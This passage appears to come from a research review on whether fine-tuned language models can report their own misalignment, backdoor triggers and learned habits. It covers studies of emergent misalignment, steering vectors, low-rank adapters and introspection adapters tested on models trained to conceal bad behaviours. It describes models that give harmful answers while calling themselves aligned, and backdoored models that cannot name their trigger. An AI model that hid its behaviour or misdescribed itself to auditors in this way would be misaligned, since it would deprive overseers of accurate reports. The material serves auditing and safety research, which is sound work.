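The model may instead be speaking in character. On the persona explanation, a malicious assistant calls itself malicious and gives malicious advice because both fit the character. Its self-reports would then usually match its behaviour without any self-examination. They would stop matching if training changed how the character acts but not how it describes itself.

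A model may also make up a reason for a bad decision from any odd detail in the prompt. If so, it should pick whichever detail stands out, and an outsider who had read the same prompt could guess the reason equally well.

The simplest possibility is that fine-tuning adds a fixed shift to the model's internal activity, which changes both its behavior and its self-descriptions. If so, adding the same shift to the original model should reproduce both changes.

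These readings overlap because training could change the persona through a fixed push, so evidence for one does not always count against another.

### Naming a trigger

Invention explains the model's talk of fraud in the Singapore case, but not why each model in the distractor test named its own trigger, because an outsider who saw both cues could not have known which one was the trigger.

Philosophers use the term privileged access for the ability to know one's own states better than an outsider can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case where a language model lacks it. When the model writes a "crazy" sentence and then estimates its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, it generally gives a high figure whatever the true setting. Another model that reads the same prompt and sentence estimates the temperature just as well. The overview *Agentic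 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. One model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model could after training on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that introspection in a strong sense takes more than privileged access. The model must also represent its internal state as its own, not merely react to it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be very reliable without monitoring anything in that sense. In the paper's experiments, when a prompt pushed four open models towards a concept, they often mistook this for direct tampering with their internal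 activity, even with explicit instructions to tell the two apart.

The Singapore reasoning looks more like a reaction. The model writes it before it decides, so the remark about fraud may be a step in the misbehaviour rather than a report on it. The trigger may bring up a hostile thought about Singapore, which then leads to the bad decision. The claim that Singapore doesn't care about security is also about the country rather than the model, so it is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a statement such as "I behave worse when Singapore comes up".

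### Self-ratings that follow behaviour

Asking a model to rate its own character is a more direct test. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then realigned each model by training it on correct answers or secure code. At every stage, the model rated itself in four formats on scales such as harmless to harmful. In one format, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

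The models' self-ratings rose with misalignment and fell with realignment. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rating and measured harmfulness was 0.79. None of the prompts included examples of the model's own behaviour, so it could not have inferred its rating from such examples.

The models' self-ratings matched their measured harmfulness less closely after realignment. Training on correct trivia lowered the average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, which went back to describing themselves as harmless while still giving many harmful answers. The scoring may explain some of the gap, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a model that knew its own dispositions should have reported the harm that remained.

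The persona reading predicts the same rise and fall, since realignment restores the ordinary assistant, which calls itself harmless. Vaugrante and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, and they accept that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether the match holds across different kinds of harmful training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six datasets, including the legal and security advice from "Thought Crime". They then gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked it to choose the one it resembled more.

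Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of runs. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 92% and 97% of the test questions, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, but less sharply.

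With only two options, a model that answers badly once in ten tries might reasonably say that it resembles the aligned system more. On a graded scale, the three models that called themselves aligned rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so training had partly shifted their self-descriptions toward misalignment. The insecure-code models in the GPT-4.1 study averaged 0.36 on a similar scale, which suggests that the two studies' results are closer than they first appear.

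In another test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented one, one harmful and the other harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The risky-finance model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was harmful. A model that recognized its own behaviour would have done well in both cases. These models appear to have picked whichever answer suited the character they claimed to be, which strongly supports the persona reading.

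It also complicates that reading, because a single malicious character should not act badly and describe itself well. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that legal, security and insecure-code data strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. Deceit alone does not explain why such a character would claim to be good, because bad medical advice is deceitful too and had the opposite effect. A persona theory compatible with both results does not predict how a model will describe itself.

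This experiment used medical data from a different group. The main "Thought Crime" model was trained on that study's own medical advice, so it is unclear how that model would describe itself.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, where they doubt that there is a coherent bad character. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times, checked whether it named itself or its maker correctly, and grouped the answers by similarity. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer. Most of the misaligned models gave many, and often got their identity wrong. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code identified itself correctly until it was told to respond in a Python string, when it showed the same confusion. That kind of formatting also brings out hidden misalignment.

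The researchers tested whether the confusion matters by training two open models to say which of two summaries they had written, with the "correct" answers assigned at random. This training worsened the misalignment caused by harmful data, whether it came before or after training on that data. They conclude that emergent misalignment is the loss of a stable good character rather than the adoption of a bad one.

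However, knowing one's name and maker is different from having a consistent moral character, so a model may lose track of who made it and still regularly describe itself as harmful. In the other study, Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice chose the misaligned description almost every time. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that the model becomes a complete, stable villain, but not against a partial and uneven change in character.

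### One direction for behaviour and report

If a fixed push inside the model produces both the behaviour and the report, neither a character nor self-knowledge may be needed to explain the match. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found such a push in Gemma 3 12B. (This is a different group from OpenAI's Wang and colleagues.) They fine-tuned the model with a low-rank adapter, a small trained addition that leaves the original weights alone. For a layer with weights W and input x:

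output = Wx + c × B(Ax)

Here A and B are the small matrices that training adjusts, and c is a constant. Nearly all of the adapter's additions lay along one line, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, although the adapter could have added something different for every input.

The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, which they added to the model's activity. With this vector, Gemma chose risky options and described itself as risky about as reliably as the fine-tuned model did. The corresponding vector for safe choices pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages.

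Adding the same vector just before every answer made the model take risks only when the trigger appeared, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. This is surprising because the vector is present whether or not the trigger is. The likely explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. The vector seems to direct attention to information that only the trigger words carry, so it has little effect without them.

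The model could not report that it had a backdoor, though, and neither could a model with an ordinary adapter. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a trigger almost perfectly without being able to report that it has one. Because both models failed, it does not show that vectors in particular cannot support such reports.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how small a change is enough for a model to describe its trained behavior. The researchers used the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, in one layer. In the formula above, Ax is then a single number and B a single column, so the adapter can only add multiples of one fixed vector. After training on insecure code, the model with this adapter described its code correctly in 85% of answers, compared with 82% for a much larger adapter in every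 layer. For risky choices, both adapters reached 100%. A single vector in place of the adapter did about as well.

The vectors for risk and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine similarity close to 0 (identical directions score 1). Removing one direction from the other barely changed the reports, and a vector from one domain produced few correct reports in the other. So training had not activated a general ability to introspect. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts.

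This study asked simple questions, such as whether the model wrote secure or insecure code, and wanted one-word answers. A vector that makes the idea of insecurity more active would favour "insecure" whether or not the model represented anything about itself. Asking the same model about someone else's code would help to distinguish these two possibilities. If it called that code insecure too, the vector would represent the topic of insecurity rather than a fact about the model.

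Weckauff and colleagues provide evidence against a single direction shared by harmful behaviour and self-description. In each of their models, the direction separating harmful answers from harmless ones was almost at right angles to the direction separating "misaligned" self-ratings from "aligned" ones. Behaviour and self-description can then vary independently, as the legal and security models suggest. But the researchers measured the two directions during different tasks, and a single change early in the model's computation could have separate effects by the time it writes an answer. A better test would be to add the harmful direction while the model rates itself and see whether the rating changes.

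### When a report draws on the behaviour

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model could not get the right answer from common sense or from a stock character. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 fictional people. One, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines by features such as noise and price. Each person had random hidden weights for five features, and training showed only which product the person preferred. The researchers then worked out the weights behind the model's choices and asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state them.

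The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the weights it was using. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with the ones it was using. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller models also learned to choose well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Success in the distractor test may also depend on model size.

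A model's ability to report its learned preferences may depend on which layers store them. When the researchers removed parts of the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the accurate model stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can only use information that arrives early enough. A 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

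They also scored how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to a model's choices and to its reports, and compared the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't, over 32 matched pairs. A report can therefore draw on the same learned information as the behaviour, and researchers can check this without reading the report.

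This is the best evidence here that a model can have something like self-knowledge, within limits. The model reports how it chooses for a fictional person, which is not quite a report about itself, and it may be recalling a stored fact instead of observing a decision as it happens. A misaligned model's harmful answers could be compared with its self-ratings in the same way. If the persona reading is right for the models that call themselves harmful, their answers and ratings might still match, because one change of character would affect both. The comparison would therefore be most informative for the legal and security models.

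### Teaching models to report

Models' reports about themselves are unreliable without training, so some researchers train models to give them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its own habit. They hoped the adapter would also work on models with habits that were not in its training.

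They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden bad behaviours and extra training not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also produced many false alarms, often describing habits from its training set that the tested model did not have.

Kutsyk and Zieliński found that its success was hard to predict. Its scores on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B ranged from 0% to 100%. For example, it always caught a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but never one that switched to French entirely. When it failed, it usually named a wrong behaviour with confidence.

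They instead train a separate adapter for each model. They run the fine-tuned model on its training prompts and on neutral prompts, and take the average difference in internal activity as the direction of the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. On average, at least one of five answers to a question was right 66% of the time, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. Invented behaviours fell from 59% of all answers to 29%.

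The reports went beyond the training data in some cases. A model trained only on false trivia answers generated the statement "I tend to say things that are not true", which describes a broader tendency it did have. The automated judge counted 420 such broad reports out of 500 answers, but human raters accepted only about 30% of the ones they sampled. The reports also depended on what the model had learned. The French-switching model's reports were almost always wrong until training had instilled the behavior, then became accurate quite suddenly.

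That dependence is necessary for self-knowledge but does not establish it, since a thermometer reading also depends on the patient's temperature. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, the researchers find the relevant direction and hold it in place, and the model generates the words. This is closer to a readout in the model's own vocabulary than to a model examining itself.

The introspection adapter is a less clear case, because nobody tells it where to look. Shenoy and colleagues think it draws out knowledge the models already have, since a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance in a smaller model. But they do not claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense. Training on correct reports can also teach a model to produce them without using the internal signal they are supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in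 In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training had this effect, and that intervening on the model during training could correct it.

An auditor may not care which of these is true, as long as the reports are accurate. But both adapters have trouble identifying the trigger, which is what a backdoor hides. In one test, the introspection adapter often detected models that had learned to obey encoded harmful requests, but its reports never mentioned the code. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the names of the codes had appeared only in users' messages, which the models read but never learned to write. The same one-way learning makes an absent trigger hard to recall. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter names the behaviour but often makes up the trigger. One model correctly reported that it switched to French, but wrongly said that it did so when a user greeted it in Spanish.
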